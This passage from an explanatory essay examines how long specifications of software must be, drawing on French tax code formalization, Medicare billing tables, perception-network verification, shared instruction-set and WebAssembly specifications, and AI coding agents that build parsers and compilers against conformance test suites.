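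Tools can help find cases to check. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a program that generates hundreds of thousands of different test cases from Catala versions of French and US law in under seven hours of processor time. Someone still has to decide what the law requires in each case, so lawyers can only check a small selection.

Some of these decisions are open questions of interpretation. For example, a deadline one month after 31 January could fall on the last day of February or on 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes how programmers can state the rounding rule in Catala where legal sources settle it, and how a tool can check whether rounding affects the result. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites an experiment in which legally trained people encoded the Australian Copyright Act, and their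 versions diverged unless they had first agreed on key terms.

COHUBICOL's *Catala*, an assessment by a research project on law and computing, adds that the people who write the code usually have no authority to decide what the law means, which is up to the courts. Court rulings change, so part of the specification lies outside the statute and needs continual updating.

### The French income tax program

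Taxes offer the largest test. France's tax code has about 3,500 pages. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, reverse-engineered the program that calculates the income tax. Its 2018 version had 92,000 lines in M, a language that the tax authority designed for this purpose around 1990, and about 35,000 lines of unpublished C. Their own compiler, Mlang, translates the M rules into C or Python and removes calculations that can't affect the results a user wants. The number of remaining instructions shows where the length comes from:

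| Information about the household | Results wanted | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status and two salaries | 1 | 553 |
| 228 entries, as in the simplified online calculator | 11 | 4,172 |
| All 2,459 possible entries | 11 | 99,922 |
| All 2,459 possible entries | 10,411 | 129,683 |

The tax brackets and the treatment of ordinary couples need fewer than 1% of the instructions. The rest deal with credits, deductions and special situations, most of which never apply to a typical household.

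However, the same rules could be written in fewer than 92,000 lines. The compiled program had 656,020 instructions before optimization, five times as many as after, partly because it runs the same rules several times with different settings. M programmers also often write conditions as arithmetic, such as `positif(F) * a + (1 - positif(F)) * b` for "a if F is positive, otherwise b". Merigoux lists two more income-tax programs at the same authority, with 50,000 and 30,000 lines in different languages, though they may not cover the same cases.

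Other detail has built up in the software, as it also does in programs that don't implement a statute. To round a number, the old system adds 0.50005 instead of 0.5 and drops the fraction, so 10.49996 becomes 11. Parliament is unlikely to have chosen this rule, but Mlang has to reproduce it to match the official results. Mlang matches them on all 476 usable test cases that the authority's lawyers had written.

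A yearly change to a rule can take much less text to specify than the rule itself. PayFit's *PLF 2026* lists the income-tax thresholds before and after the 2026 budget. The first three rose from €11,497, €29,315 and €83,823 to €11,600, €29,579 and €84,577. Each new threshold is the old one plus 0.9%, rounded to the nearest euro, so a reader who has last year's law needs only one new number to update them.

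The same budget also shows how a short principle becomes a longer rule. France requires the highest earners to pay at least 20% of their income in tax. According to Mayer Brown's *Principales Mesures Issues De La Loi De Finances Pour 2026* (2026), the rule applies above €250,000 for a single person and €500,000 for a couple, and it lasts until the budget deficit falls below 3% of GDP. The law also has to define which income counts and list which tax reductions count as tax already paid. That list can't be worked out from the 20% principle, and the 2026 budget added the reduction for charitable donations to it.

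### Official use up to 2026

In 2020, Merigoux and colleagues reported that the tax authority had formally approved replacing its old M compiler with Mlang, and they expected Mlang to process all French returns within a few years. Catala appears to be further from official use. In September 2026, Inria, the French research institute that develops Catala, still described it as a research project in the *catala* package documentation. Development continues, and code.gouv.fr, the French state's index of source code, recorded changes in May 2026.

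Public services do use Publicodes, a simpler rules language. The project reports several million simulations a month, on sites that include Urssaf's business advice service and the French labor code's online guide. These simulators inform people but don't decide what anyone owes.

### Medicare's forbidden pairs

Billing rules can come even closer to a bare table. CMS's *Medicare NCCI Procedure to Procedure (PTP) Edits* describes a table of pairs of service codes that doctors should not bill together to Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. If a doctor bills both codes of a pair for the same patient on the same day, Medicare pays for the first and refuses the second, unless the doctor adds a suitable modifier (a code that marks the service as a justified exception). A program needs only a few lines to apply this rule, so almost all the content is in the pairs.

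CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, updates the table every quarter. The July 2026 update for doctors added 2,199 pairs and deleted 708, by HCC Buddy's count. In April, the agency added more than 3,750 and deleted more than 4,800, according to *Quarterly code edits are out* (Scott, 2026).

Suppose there are 15,000 billing codes, which form about 225 million ordered pairs. If the 2,199 pairs added in July were an arbitrary selection from these, listing them would take about 18 bits per pair, or 40,000 bits (5,000 bytes) in total. Stating whether a modifier can override each pair adds at most 2,199 bits. By the same calculation, a table of a million pairs would need about 1.2 million bytes.

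But the code pairs aren't arbitrary. CMS (2026) assigns each pair to one of fourteen general policies, such as the one that covers standard preparation and monitoring for anesthesia. If 55 new surgical codes each came with the same 40 preparatory services, a list of those 95 codes, about 1,300 bits, would determine all 2,200 pairs. The separate table for hospitals gained 2,177 pairs in July, so the two updates probably share most of their content.

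The fourteen policies don't determine the table, though. One of them covers "mutually exclusive procedures", and someone with medical knowledge has to decide which procedures those are. CMS also withdrew pairs that had blocked separate payment for giving a flu, pneumococcal or hepatitis B vaccine together with a COVID-19 vaccine. The shortest description of the table is probably much shorter than the arbitrary-choice estimate, but it still has to include many individual medical and administrative decisions.

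### Short properties of taxes and benefits

Reviewers might hope to check general properties instead of all the rules. One candidate is that earning more never leaves a household with less:

```
if x <= y, then x - tax(x) + benefits(x) <= y - tax(y) + benefits(y)
```

Like the bank's conservation rule, this line is only a partial specification, and it holds even if nobody pays anything.

Real rules also violate the property. Medicare charges higher premiums above certain income thresholds, so one extra dollar of income can cost a retiree hundreds of dollars a year. A program that satisfied the property would calculate these premiums wrongly. French family benefits have special rules for households just above an income threshold, presumably to soften the drop. These rules bring the benefits closer to satisfying the short property, but they make the law longer.

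*Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* describes a prototype that uses an automated logic solver to infer general properties of the French income tax. Such properties are more useful for judging the law than for specifying the program. For example, Merigoux and colleagues plan to search for households whose tax rises excessively with each additional euro of income, which could raise questions about the law's legality.

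### AI systems that translate statutes

Language models could take over much of the translation. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* cites attempts from 2026 to have models formalize US tax provisions, write Catala code, and take the certification test for volunteer tax preparers.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a language model translate statutes into an extension of Catala that can also express obligations and time, and that a small checker, independent of the model, then examine the result. Such a checker could reject rules that contradict each other, but it would not catch €459 in place of €59.47, because both amounts fit the formula equally well.

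*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares several formalizations of the same law by the decisions they produce, so it doesn't need a correct version in advance. Logical differences between the versions are turned into concrete scenarios for a person to judge. For example, one translation of section 121 might read "two years" as 730 days and another as 24 calendar months. They would disagree about a seller who lived in the home for 730 days that included a 29 February, one day short of two calendar years. A lawyer can settle that question without reading either program. But if all the translations omit the exception for overseas families with one child, the comparison produces no scenario about it because they agree.

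## Perception components: behavior specified by examples

Parliaments have written down very long tax rules, but nobody has written down a rule for deciding whether a camera image shows a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) treats the task as a function from pixel arrays to "yes" or "no". A small color image of 96 by 96 pixels consists of 27,648 numbers from 0 to 255, so a complete specification would have to give the answer for about 10^66,583 possible images.

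Rules can only partly specify what counts as a pedestrian. The same paper suggests that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is very probably a pedestrian. That leaves out a person in a wheelchair or one half hidden behind a parked car. The rule also depends on legs and heads, which nobody has a formula for in terms of pixels either. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examine the main safety standard for car electronics, which assumes that engineers can fully specify every component. They suggest partial rules where possible, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet. But they cite evidence that rules capture human categories only partly and that people need examples too, and they take seriously the idea that recognizing pedestrians may be "inherently unspecifiable".

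The one-line specification "Answer yes if a person looking at the image would see a pedestrian" is short because, like "do whatever the old program does", it refers to something the reader already has. But a proof checker can't consult a person, and neither can a program while the car is moving.

### Labelled examples in place of a definition

In practice, engineers collect images, have people label them, and require a certain accuracy. The best-documented example is the simpler task of deciding whether an image contains a person, using a chip with a few hundred kilobytes of memory. The usual dataset was Visual Wake Words until *Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger and cleaner one.

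Some of the specification consists of explicit decisions. In Wake Vision, a painting of a person does not count as a person, and people who fill less than 5% of the image are left out by default. The cutoff is 0.5% in Visual Wake Words as *MicroNets* (2020) describes it and 2.5% in the version that *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021) uses. These decisions affect performance. On people far from the camera, networks trained on Wake Vision scored 0.59 and those trained on Visual Wake Words scored 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed people and false alarms.

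The rest of the specification is in the images. MLPerf Tiny requires networks in one category to label at least 80% of the test images correctly. This requirement is precise but very loose, because two networks that are each right on 86% of the images can disagree on as many as 28% of them. A network that missed everyone in dark clothing could pass if the test set had few such people.

The labels also contain mistakes. Banbury and colleagues estimate from samples of 500 images that 7.8% of the labels in Visual Wake Words are wrong. A perfect detector would therefore score about 92%, and a network that scored higher would have learned some of the mistakes. The researchers paid $7,000 to have about 70,000 Wake Vision images relabelled, which reduced the error rate in the validation and test sets to 2.2%.

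A test set is easy to review, unlike a long formal specification. Wake Vision's test set has 55,762 images, which a person could review in 31 hours at two seconds each. However, at 96 by 96 pixels, the images take up 1.5 gigabytes, thousands of times more than the networks they test, and the reviewer has approved the right answers for only those images.

### Compressed networks as an upper limit

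The minimum specification size for such a task depends on the required accuracy. If half of the test images contain people, a program that always answers "no" is right half the time and fits on one line. Any network that achieves a higher accuracy gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest program with that accuracy. *Pex* (2022) lists several networks for Visual Wake Words, including one of 101 kB with 83.8% accuracy, one of 128 kB with 86.7%, and one of 606 kB with 89.1%. The 101 kB network is about five times as large as the insurer's table of 10,000 rates.

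A network's description can be much shorter than its number of weights suggests. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, start from fixed initial weights and train only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random mapping turns into changes to all the weights. They round these numbers to a few distinct values and compress them. This reduces a network for recognizing handwritten digits to 0.38 KB, and one for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, to 46.3 KB. These lengths assume that the reader already has the decoding software, so they are upper limits on conditional complexity.

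Lotfi and colleagues wanted short descriptions because these limit how badly a network can do on new images. In its simplest form, the limit is

```
error on new images <= error on training images + sqrt((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n))
```

where L is the length of the description in bits, n is the number of training images, and d is the probability that the guarantee fails. There are only 2^L descriptions of L bits, so when n is much larger than L, it is unlikely that one of them fits all the training images by luck. For a person detector of 101 kB and the 1.25 million images in Wake Vision's cleaner training set, the last term is 47 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless. A 10 kB network would bring it down to 15 points.

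Lotfi and colleagues use a tighter version of the formula to guarantee an error rate of at most 11.6% on the digits. For ImageNet, they can guarantee only an error rate of at most about 94% on new images, so 46.3 KB is a poor indication of what accurate recognition needs.

They also shuffled the labels of a set of photographs, which made the labels as arbitrary as the insurer's rates. Any network that fitted the shuffled labels was larger than the training data, even after compression. Real labels therefore have a great deal of structure, and a network is a much shorter description of them than a list.

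### Why there is no matching lower limit

Nobody knows how much shorter the description could get. In 2018, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* gave the first useful guarantees of this kind for ImageNet, with a compressed size of 358 KB. Four years later the compressed size was 87% lower, and Lotfi and colleagues think they are probably not close to the theoretical limit.

The counting argument can't supply a lower limit, because it concerns arbitrary tables and the labels are far from arbitrary. Chaitin's limit rules out proofs of a high lower limit for any particular function. An even more basic obstacle for pedestrian recognition is that a theorem needs a mathematical definition of the function, and the only definition available is what people say when they look at a picture. One could fix a test set and ask whether any 10 kB program labels 90% of it correctly, but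 a proof that none does would have to exclude all 2^80,000 possible programs.

The claim that perception cannot have a short specification is therefore a conjecture. The best evidence for it is that engineers turned to machine learning for these tasks because they could not write clear requirements, as Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. The falling sizes of compressed networks are evidence against a very high lower limit, but they don't help reviewers much, because nobody could tell by reading 5 kB of compressed weights whether the detector recognizes a child on a scooter.

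### Stability under small changes

Since no complete specification is available, researchers verify partial ones. They were already looking for suitable properties in 2018, when Seshia and colleagues published the survey *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, which *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) cites. The most common property for perception networks is that tiny changes to an image x don't change the label:

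```
for every image x' that differs from x by at most e in each color value:
    f(x') = f(x)
```

A network that always answers "no" satisfies this for every image. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably labels correctly under every allowed change. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for networks trained specifically to be easy to certify:

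| Images | Largest change per color value | Correct on unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

People can't see a brightness change of 1/255, which is a single step on the usual scale. Even so, about 5% of the 60,000 checks for this comparison and its companion networks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

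The competition's largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its test properties cover changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers have two or three layers and correctly classify about 60% of unchanged images. The object detector is a cut-down version of YOLOv2 for images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its specification requires that at least one box still report the same object after the image is changed. Three traffic-sign networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters.

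As in 2025, the leading tools compute limits on the network's output for a whole set of images at once, and split the problem into cases when the limits are too loose. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's contest, which already used shared file formats and hardware of equal cost. The tools do not have to produce independently checkable proofs, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer on the main benchmarks that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample.

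### Consistency over time and comparison with people

A pedestrian who is visible in one video frame should not vanish in the next. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) introduces a logic for such requirements, with formulas about how the boxes around detected objects move and overlap from frame to frame. For example, a formula can require that an object in the middle of the picture still has a box in the next frame and that the two boxes overlap. Checking this needs no human labels, because the formulas refer to the perception system's own boxes. A system that never detects any objects therefore also satisfies the example.

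Hu and colleagues tie the requirement to human vision instead. They considered eight kinds of image damage, including frost, blur and noise, and measured the visible change on a scale from 0 to 1. About 2,000 people judged whether images shown for a fifth of a second contained a car. The network's threshold is the amount of visible change at which people's answers became significantly worse. With frost, for example, the network's accuracy must not fall when the visible change is 0.84 or less. A second requirement, with its own thresholds, is that the network keep giving the same answer, whether or not it is right.

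The text is short, with two thresholds for each of the eight kinds of damage, but it relies on a formula for visible change and a collection of images. None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some of the gaps were small. For example, noise lowered the accuracy of the widely used network ResNet-50 from 99.5% to 99.1%.

The accuracy requirement compares a network's accuracy after the change only with its accuracy before it. In Hu and colleagues' example, a network passes if it is right on one image in three both before and after the change. The thresholds also apply only to recognizing cars in one type of image. For a set of low-resolution images, the frost threshold was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The method does not cover hazards that develop over time.

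*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes including a second trained network in the specification. A rule could then be "if the second network detects a pedestrian ahead, the driving network must not accelerate". This gives a prover a mathematical definition of "pedestrian", but a reviewer would still have to judge whether that definition is right, which is the original problem.

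### Specifying the vehicle instead

People want a car that doesn't hit anyone, and they don't care what label it gives each image. The movement of a car follows well-known physics, so its required behavior is much easier to write down. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 7 m/s². It needs about 21 meters to stop. If its distance estimates are off by at most 2 meters, it is safe to brake whenever the reported distance to a pedestrian standing in its path falls to 23 meters. The proof needs only one fact about perception:

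```
whenever a pedestrian stands in the car's path at 21 meters or more, within camera range,
  perception reports the pedestrian, with an error of at most 2 meters
```

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls such assumptions perception contracts. Researchers have used them to prove properties of whole systems, and *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) mentions work that does the reverse, deriving accuracy requirements for perception from the system's safety requirements. Because no detector is perfect, the assumption is often a probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) cites models of taxiing aircraft that use a table of how often a network confuses one situation with another.

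The bound has to count whole encounters, because the error rate on single images is not enough to predict how often a detector will miss a person entirely. If each miss were independent and had a probability of 1%, a detector that processes ten images a second would almost never miss the same person ten times in a row. But a detector that doesn't recognize someone in a bulky costume will probably miss that person in every image.

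Showing that a detector rarely fails also takes a lot of data. If it handles n independent encounters without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million encounters without a failure. The labels would also have to be far more accurate than Wake Vision's, 2.2% of which are wrong. At that error rate, nearly all the recorded failures would be labelling mistakes.

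Salay and colleagues suggest running several detectors trained on different data and treating disagreement as a warning. If two detectors each missed one pedestrian in a thousand, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But independence is an assumption about rare cases, and testing it directly requires as many encounters as testing the pair.

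The encounters also have to resemble those the car will meet. Salay and colleagues warn that a measured error rate may not hold in operation and that dangerous situations are often rare in the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* therefore adds a step that checks the model of perception in the environment where the system will run. Such a check is still needed when the proof covers the whole control loop. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calculates every state a system can reach, but it uses a learned substitute for the camera's observations. The result holds for the real system only if the substitute covers what the camera can deliver.

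A reviewer can check the braking rule in a few minutes, but what "pedestrian" means for the car depends on which encounters the testers chose and how people labelled them. If the tests included no one in a wheelchair, the bound does not cover people in wheelchairs, even though the rule appears to protect them.

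## Sharing one large specification among many implementations

Counting all its parts, SibylFS is longer than a small file system such as SpecFS, so it saves no reading for someone who has only one file system to check. But Ridge and colleagues ran it on over 40 combinations of file systems and operating systems, and nobody had to review it again for each one. A specification at least as long as the code can still save work if people review it once and use it for many programs.

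Let S be the length of the specification and C the length of a clean implementation. Let N be the number of implementations, and u the fraction of the specification that people have to review again because it has changed. Reviewing the specification means reading S(1 + u) lines, and reviewing every implementation means reading N × C lines. The specification is cheaper when

```
S(1 + u) < N x C
```

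With the 5,981 lines of SibylFS as S and the 4,300 lines of SpecFS as C, this gives:

| Implementations | Lines of code to review | The specification is cheaper if u is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,300 | never cheaper |
| 2 | 8,600 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 12,900 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 43,000 | 6.18 |

Two implementations are enough unless people have to reread almost half the specification. With ten, they could reread all of it six times.

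These two figures differ in scope, however, because SibylFS describes four variants of POSIX behavior and SpecFS only one, with fewer errors. Correcting for this would make the comparison more favorable to the specification. But if a line of logic takes twice as long to read as a line of C, the specification saves reading time only when there are at least three implementations and hardly anything changes.

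The inequality also assumes that a proof connects every implementation to the specification, since otherwise somebody still has to read the code. And it assumes that users trust a single review. If ten companies each read the specification themselves, they read 10 × S lines instead of 10 × C, which saves nothing when S and C are equal.

Most of the gain comes from sharing, and the shared text can be an implementation instead of a conventional specification. People could review one clean implementation and have a machine prove the others equivalent to it, for a total of only C(1 + u). This fails when the implementations legitimately differ. For example, a clean file system that lists names alphabetically would rule out every file system that lists them in another order, so the shared text has to leave such choices open.

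### Instruction sets

Processor designers have shared specifications of this kind. An instruction set defines the instructions a processor can execute and what each one does. Most of the definition is case analysis, with one entry per instruction. It is easy to turn into a program that imitates the processor, so the specification and a clean implementation are more or less the same text.

Arm's machine-readable specification had 43,000 lines for v8-A, the version used in phones, and 15,000 for v8-M, the version for small embedded chips, according to slides from ARM Research (2016). Of the 43,000 lines, 26,000 describe instructions and most of the others describe exceptions, memory and debugging. v8-A processors also have 586 system registers with 3,951 fields.

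Arm licenses its instruction set to other companies, and *Creating Formal Specifications of Real World Artifacts* (Reid, 2017) gives a figure of 16 billion processors a year. N counts different designs rather than individual processors, because a billion copies of one chip need only one review. It also counts the compilers, operating systems and verification tools that depend on the same text.

Even ARM's heavily used architecture specification contained mistakes that only testing found. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to generate the executable specification and the printed manual from the same source. Testing the specification also revealed bugs in the things the team tested it with.

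RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may use. RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA* is written in Sail, a language for specifying instruction sets. An early version had a few thousand lines and was complete enough to boot Linux. According to OCaml's package index, Sail can generate documentation, working emulators, definitions for proof assistants, and input for tools that study how processors order memory operations. For RISC-V's vector instructions, the Sail model disagreed with Spike, an older simulator, on 0.23% of tests with valid instructions and 3.73% of tests with invalid ones, and some of the model's checks for invalid instructions were faulty.

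Several groups have proved zkVMs correct against this one model. These zkVMs run RISC-V programs and produce a short cryptographic proof of each result, so that other people can accept the result without repeating the computation. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* reports a proof in Lean that all the core components of its zkVM follow the official specification. Axiom reports the same for all 45 basic instructions of its OpenVM, and says the work found no bugs in the circuits. Nethermind's *From CertiPlonk to zkVMs* describes a third project, Pico, which builds on the other two. All three could use a Lean translation of the Sail model that an earlier grant had paid for.

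This is the closest match to the cost model, since there are three implementations, one specification and machine-checked proofs. But according to zkSecurity, work of this kind has almost entirely targeted soundness, which means that the system never accepts a proof of a run that the specification forbids. A zkVM that never produced any proof would also be sound. zkSecurity also found bugs in the executors, which run the program before the proof is made, although none led to an accepted proof of a wrong result. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports much of this work, argues that even a weaker theorem with extra assumptions is useful because it shows security experts where to look.

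Anyone relying on the proofs must also trust the translation. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) notes that the definitions Sail generates for the proof assistant Rocq depend on a translator outside the proof. If the Lean translation contained an error, every proof based on it would be about the wrong instruction set.

Hardware designers also use Sail models. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) connects one to the verification tools that chip makers use, which the standard Sail tools had not supported. Having both hardware and software users helps reveal errors in the specification. If it is too strict, chip designers notice because their proofs fail. If it is too loose, the chip proofs succeed easily, but people verifying software on top of it can't prove what they need.

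### WebAssembly

Programmers compile C or Rust to WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run. Chrome, Firefox and Safari each have their own engine for it. The standard has included a complete formal definition from the start, and before the first version came out, a computer had checked a proof that valid programs can't reach undefined behavior.

*SpecTec has been adopted* (Rossberg, 2025) describes three versions of the WebAssembly specification. The standard contained the formal rules and a prose version that the editors had translated from them by hand. The people who maintained the proofs translated the rules by hand again. The cost model therefore counts S, and every change to it, three times. In March 2025, the hand-written proofs covered most but not all of version 2.0, and the designers had already accepted many later additions.

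SpecTec is a language for writing WebAssembly's rules once and generating the formulas, the prose, an interpreter and Rocq definitions from them. The interpreter passes every applicable test in the official suite. While building SpecTec, its developers found numerous bugs in hand-written prose that had been in the published standard for years. *Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec* (2024) reports that SpecTec also detected errors that people had already corrected, and ten more in five proposals that were ready for inclusion in the next version. These errors occurred even though the specification had expert authors, a formal definition and several independent engines.

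In 2025, the interpreter still relied on older code for reading and validating programs, and people still wrote the rules for arithmetic by hand. Rossberg doesn't give the length of the specification, but he says that writing out every rule helps keep it short, because designers can see how much text a feature's special cases add and simplify the feature before anybody depends on it. The people who specified TCP decades after its release couldn't simplify it this way.

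### Test suites that coding agents build against

Most shared standards have no formal specification, but many have a conformance suite, which programmers can treat as an informal specification. A suite works for a program in any language and doesn't require a proof. A coding agent can also run it to see at once whether it has made progress.

HTML parsing has an unusually good test suite, html5lib-tests, with thousands of cases of malformed pages. In Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, Emil Stenström describes how agents wrote a parser of about 3,000 lines of Python that passes every test, though he says he still doesn't properly know HTML parsing. None of the other parsers he tried passed 90% of the tests, and html5lib passed 88%.

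Willison then had an agent write a 9,000-line JavaScript version, using eight prompts in about four hours, part of which he spent on other things (Willison, 2025, *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*). The agent skipped 13 tests, which involve pages with scripts. Within days, other programmers had made versions in OCaml and Swift (Willison, 2025, *swift-justhtml*). Nobody had to read the 9,000 tests, because people trusted the suite after makers of older parsers had relied on it for years. The cost model assumes this kind of shared review.

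The suite was still a partial specification. Stenström measured which lines of his parser the tests used and told the agent to delete the rest. The part that builds the page structure shrank from 786 lines to 453, and all the tests still passed. He had the agent write a program that generated strange pages at random, and some of them crashed the parser. After repairs, the parser handled 3 million generated pages without a crash. But this test detects only crashes, so a parser that built the wrong structure from a strange page would pass it.

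Later problems with JustHTML lay outside the suite's scope. JustHTML can also sanitize a page, which means removing dangerous code so that a website can safely display text from strangers. The test groups in Willison's summary cover splitting the text, building the structure, writing it out again and character encodings, but not sanitizing. OSV's *justhtml has sanitization bypass in custom policies and programmatic DOM* (2026) describes several ways dangerous content could survive, mostly when users had changed the default settings. OSV's *justhtml before 1.15.0 Multiple Security Issues* (2026) covers an earlier group of flaws and rates them critical.

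In a larger experiment, Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reports that 16 agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a bootable Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a notoriously hard one from GCC, the standard open-source compiler. For the kernel, Carlini used GCC itself as the specification. His test program compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, so if the kernel failed to run, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had compiled.

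Regehr (2026) looked for errors in the new compiler with two tools that generate random C programs. Csmith compares the results of different compilers, while YARPGen can predict what its programs should print. An earlier test by others had found that the compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Many of the bugs came from confusing signed and unsigned numbers. For example, `-8u` means 4,294,967,288 in C, but the compiler could treat it as −8. Regehr says that these are mostly the mistakes of someone who hasn't read the C standard closely. After a coding agent fixed 11 bugs, about 200,000 programs from each tool revealed no more, which puts the failure rate on such programs below about 1.5 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

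So a compiler with a 99% pass rate was wrong on about 9% of the random programs in that first test, yet needed only 11 fixes to look correct. Regehr had expected the errors, but he wasn't sure so few fixes would be enough, because the agents could have fitted the compiler so closely to its tests that it was beyond repair. Mature compilers also have bugs that their own tests miss, and RISE finds such bugs in GCC by continuously running the same two tools on it.

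Random programs from these tools are also all valid C, so they can't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that the compiler often fails to report errors the standard requires it to report, such as arithmetic on whole records or two declarations of the same name. Free tests exist for all 80 relevant clauses, but nobody had included them in the compiler's tests. Compiling projects such as Linux would not have exposed the gap, because their code already compiles.

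The missing tests can be the important ones. In early 2026 Cloudflare had an AI system rebuild Next.js, a web framework, in a week. Cloudflare's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* calls the result experimental and mentions over 1,700 tests. According to PentesterLab (2026), the company behind Next.js soon reported seven vulnerabilities in the rebuild, two of them critical, and the security firm Hacktron confirmed 24. One of them exposed a logged-in user's data to everybody else. Hacktron explains that functional tests check what a program should do, whereas vulnerabilities come from interactions nobody wrote a test for. Years of attacks and repairs had made the original safer, but those repairs were in its code and not in the tests.

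### Cases with machine-checked proofs

A proof closes some of these holes. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents lean-zip, an AI translation of the compression library zlib. It passes zlib's tests, and Lean has checked a proof of this theorem for data of less than a gigabyte:

```
decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

Any compression library could use the same line, so N could be very large. But the line is only a partial specification. A library that stored everything uncompressed would satisfy it, and so would one with a private format that no other program can read, so the tests have to cover compatibility. The post at kirancodes.me describes testing the library for bugs despite the proof. According to the summary in *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026), 105 million runs found two bugs, both in code that the proof didn't cover.

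Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* takes reuse further by defining a correct translation once for a whole class of tasks. AI systems translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean and proved the translations faithful. People spent about two days on the project, and Theorem Labs estimates that a manual translation would have taken 2.75 years. Because one definition covers every statement, the human work hardly depends on how many statements there are. As in the Bun port, the original text already determines what the new one should mean, so this approach wouldn't help with a program that has no predecessor.

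### Errors in the shared text

Suppose ten teams implement a standard from its prose, and each has a 5% chance of misreading a certain rule. On average, 0.5 of the ten programs will get the rule wrong. If the teams instead work from one formal specification, whose writer has the same 5% chance of misreading the rule, the average is the same, but either all ten programs are wrong or none are. If all ten are wrong, comparing them won't reveal the mistake, and an attacker who finds it can exploit every program.

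On the other hand, more people might notice an error in a shared specification. If each of 20 users has an independent 10% chance of spotting the error, the probability that it survives is about 12%. Slides from Arm (2017) list specifications among the things that users of verified software have to trust, and require specifications to have multiple users for this reason.

Users only notice an error in the specification if they compare it with something else. The makers of SP1, OpenVM and Pico proved that their systems match the specification, but such a proof can succeed even if the specification is wrong. An error can show up when a processor behaves differently, an old program stops working, or a second specification differs from the first. Reid (2017) recommends testing specifications, using them for several purposes, and writing "meta-specifications", which are statements that the specification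 itself should satisfy. For v8-M, Arm's researchers wrote the security guarantees as higher-level meta-specifications that processor designers without training in formal methods could review, and had a machine check the specification against them.

### Standards that change

Shared standards change often. Arm published its machine-readable specification for v8.2 in April 2017 and v8.3 that July. RISC-V International released version 0.10 of its Sail model in February 2026. If 15% of a specification like SibylFS changed every year, after five years people would have reviewed 1.75 times its original length, or 10,467 lines. That is more than the combined length of two 4,300-line implementations but less than that of three.

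But the implementations have to change too. If each needs the same share of its text reviewed as the specification does, the inequality becomes S(1 + u) < N × C × (1 + u), and u cancels. With the file-system figures, two implementations are then enough, however often the standard changes. Changes are mostly a problem when they affect only the specification, or several copies of it, as with WebAssembly.

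### Programs with one implementation

Most business software has a single implementation, so N is 1. A shop might need its delivery-fee table on its website, in its app and in its warehouse, but it will usually keep the table on one server that all three can query. People write several implementations for reasons such as different hardware, competing companies or a need for speed, none of which applies to the shop.

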